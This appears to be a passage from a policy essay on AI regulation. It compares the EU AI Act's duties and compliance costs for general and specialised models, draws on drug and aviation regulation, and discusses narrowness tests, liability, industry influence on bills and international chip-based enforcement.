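The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates general-purpose models as a category and most other AI according to its use. The maker of a general-purpose model has to document it, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and the maker must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents.

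Specialised products often face heavier duties. An AI that sorts job applications counts as high-risk, and so does the AI in many medical devices. A company that sells a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its data quality, keep records, provide for human oversight and show that the system meets the rules before it goes on sale. A start-up with a single hiring tool may well spend more per customer on compliance than the maker of a general model.

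Under the break-even rule, compliance costs can change a buyer's choice between a specialist and a general model only if they differ between the two. Suppose compliance adds $300,000 to the $90,000 it costs to build a hiring specialist. If the general model doesn't incur that cost, the specialist needs $390,000 / $0.09, or about 4.3 million tasks, to pay for itself instead of one million. But the duties depend on how a model is used, so a company that adapts a general model to sort job applications has to meet them too. The $300,000 then applies to both options, and the threshold returns to one million.

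The law as written places no extra burden on specialised AI, but its enforcement may. Regulators can easily find a product sold as a hiring assistant, but they will rarely notice a recruiter who pastes CVs into an ordinary chatbot.

The Act also contains an exemption that favours assembly lines. A system in a sensitive field such as hiring usually isn't classed as high-risk if it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for someone else's assessment, and doesn't profile people. A system that converts applications to a standard format might qualify, but one that ranks the applicants would not. A company could split a hiring system into several small AIs and argue that only one of them is high-risk, unless regulators treated the whole line as a single system.

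The duties on general models are unlikely to push many buyers towards specialised AI. If compliance cost a developer $50 million a year and its model did ten billion tasks in that time, the price would rise by half a cent per task. The number of tasks at which specialised AI becomes cheaper would fall only from one million to about 947,000.

Aguirre thinks the Act will reduce some risks, but criticises its limited power over American companies and its exemption for military AI. He also points out that it doesn't treat AGI or superintelligence as an unacceptable risk.

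### What drugs and aircraft show

Tegmark uses the morning-sickness drug thalidomide to explain why companies should have to prove their products are safe before selling them. The FDA held up the drug because it wasn't satisfied with the safety data, and the United States had only a handful of cases. Around 10,000 babies were born with damaged limbs, mostly in countries that had allowed its sale. This history supports his argument better than his own account, which described thalidomide as an American disaster.

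That protection is slow. Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process in the United States or Europe. On the same timetable, GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, would have reached the public in about 2026. People would have avoided some harm but gone without most of what they now use AI for. Sick people suffer much of the harm when a medicine is delayed, and delaying AI could also harm them if it would have helped to find a medicine. Amodei wants regulators to approve AI-designed drugs faster, though he also wants stricter rules on AI itself.

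Delays from regulatory review would favour specialised AI in markets where specialists stay useful for longer than general models. A three-month review would take up more than half of the five months that Claude Fable 5 spent as Anthropic's latest model of that line, but only about 4% of the life of a protein predictor that stays in use for six years. Reviews also make specialists more expensive to build, though, and a firm with few customers may not recover the cost, a problem drug companies also have with rare diseases.

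Regulators approve a drug for particular uses, which is closer to Wang's idea than anything in the AI bills. But once a drug is on sale, doctors can usually prescribe it for other conditions. People could likewise use an AI approved for tax advice for other tasks if its owner had left its other abilities in place.

Ball pointed out that the Federal Aviation Administration sets standards for aircraft parts, down to the chemistry of the turbine blades, and for how the companies that make them manage risk. It doesn't require a manufacturer to prove that its plane will never crash. Engineers can't yet divide a large neural network into parts that could be regulated this way. But they could write a separate specification for each AI on an assembly line, so rules of this type might favour Wang's design. An inspector would still have to test the hand-offs between the AIs, because parts that pass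 individually can fail together.

### Who decides what counts as narrow?

Any law that regulates specialised AI more lightly needs a test for what counts as specialised, and experts already disagree about whether AlphaFold does. Legislators often use something easier to measure. The bill that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The Frontier Act bases its audits on a company's revenue and resources (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Neither bill measures the range of tasks a model can do, so a huge weather model could fall under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill while a small general assistant escaped it.

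Aguirre would make the developer prove that a system is narrow. This seems sensible, but it would be difficult for companies that make specialists the usual way, by fine-tuning a general model. A company that did this for tax law would have to show that the model had lost its knowledge of chemistry and hacking. A company that had trained a model only on tax documents would find this easier but might have a worse product. Narrowness also doesn't guarantee safety, and Aguirre suggests that an expert virology AI should probably face stricter rules even if it were narrow and passive. Liability handles that case better than a test of breadth, because it depends on the harm a system causes.

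Another objection is that people can connect narrow tools to make a broad agent, as in a patchwork AGI. Aguirre supports building general systems from parts that are each far from AGI, as long as people could understand and control the whole. His speed limit applies to connected networks as a whole, so a company couldn't avoid it by splitting up its model.

But the speed limit may be too loose to catch a large team of agents. The group that solved the Navier–Stokes problem wrote about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, or 410,000 a second. If the model used a trillion parameters per token, at two operations each, the writing took about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, less than a hundredth of the limit. Reading would add to that, perhaps by a lot. The limit on total computing, though, might have prevented OpenAI from training the model.

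Joint liability could also discourage open assembly lines. Suppose a small company sells an AI that reads invoices, and a customer builds it into an agent that causes serious harm. If a court held the small company partly responsible, victims might seek the full damages from it. That risk would give the company good reason to sell only to customers it trusted, or to leave the market to large companies that build every part themselves.

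### Who writes the rules, and who can ignore them

Ball fears that established interests would use a licensing agency to stop changes they dislike, for example by insisting that no AI may cause job losses. Such a rule could affect specialised AI first, because a tax AI threatens one profession, which can organise against it, while a general assistant takes a little work from many professions.

Large AI companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves. A draft bill that leaked from Anthropic in October 2026 would have let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Safety advocates complained that the bill would make dangerous models harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it, as Stanciuc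 reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI praised Amodei's November essay but wrote on social media that the October draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported, as Common Dreams reports. President Trump, by contrast, said that the rules industry leaders were asking for would bankrupt them.

Legislators can reduce the advantage of large companies by exempting small ones that fall below a computing or revenue threshold. Even so, if only a few companies could afford a licence for general AI, smaller ones would have to rent a general model and build specialised products on it. The number of specialised products might then rise while control of general AI became more concentrated.

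Politicians' most common objection is foreign competition. A country that held its companies to specialised AI would still have excellent drug design and driverless cars, but would fall behind wherever general models do better. The country could make foreign companies meet its standards before selling there, as it does with medicines. But that wouldn't stop a rival government from using general AI for weapons or research, or people at home from downloading foreign models with public weights.

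Tegmark expects the United States and China each to hold back out of self-interest, and thinks the two could then press the rest of the world to follow. Aguirre also thinks each country would first have to decide this separately, but he wants a treaty with verification as well. He would enforce it through the hardware, because very few companies can make advanced AI chips. The chips could be designed to connect to only a limited number of others, or to stop working unless the authorities kept renewing their permission.

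Ball doubts that countries would cooperate. Amodei would rely less on agreement and more on keeping China behind, by blocking its access to chips and foreign data centres and protecting American models from theft. In his November essay he wrote that combining these controls with domestic regulation would give "the best of both worlds", as The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports. A longer lead would give American companies more time for safety work, though it might push China to race, as Tegmark warned about the entente.
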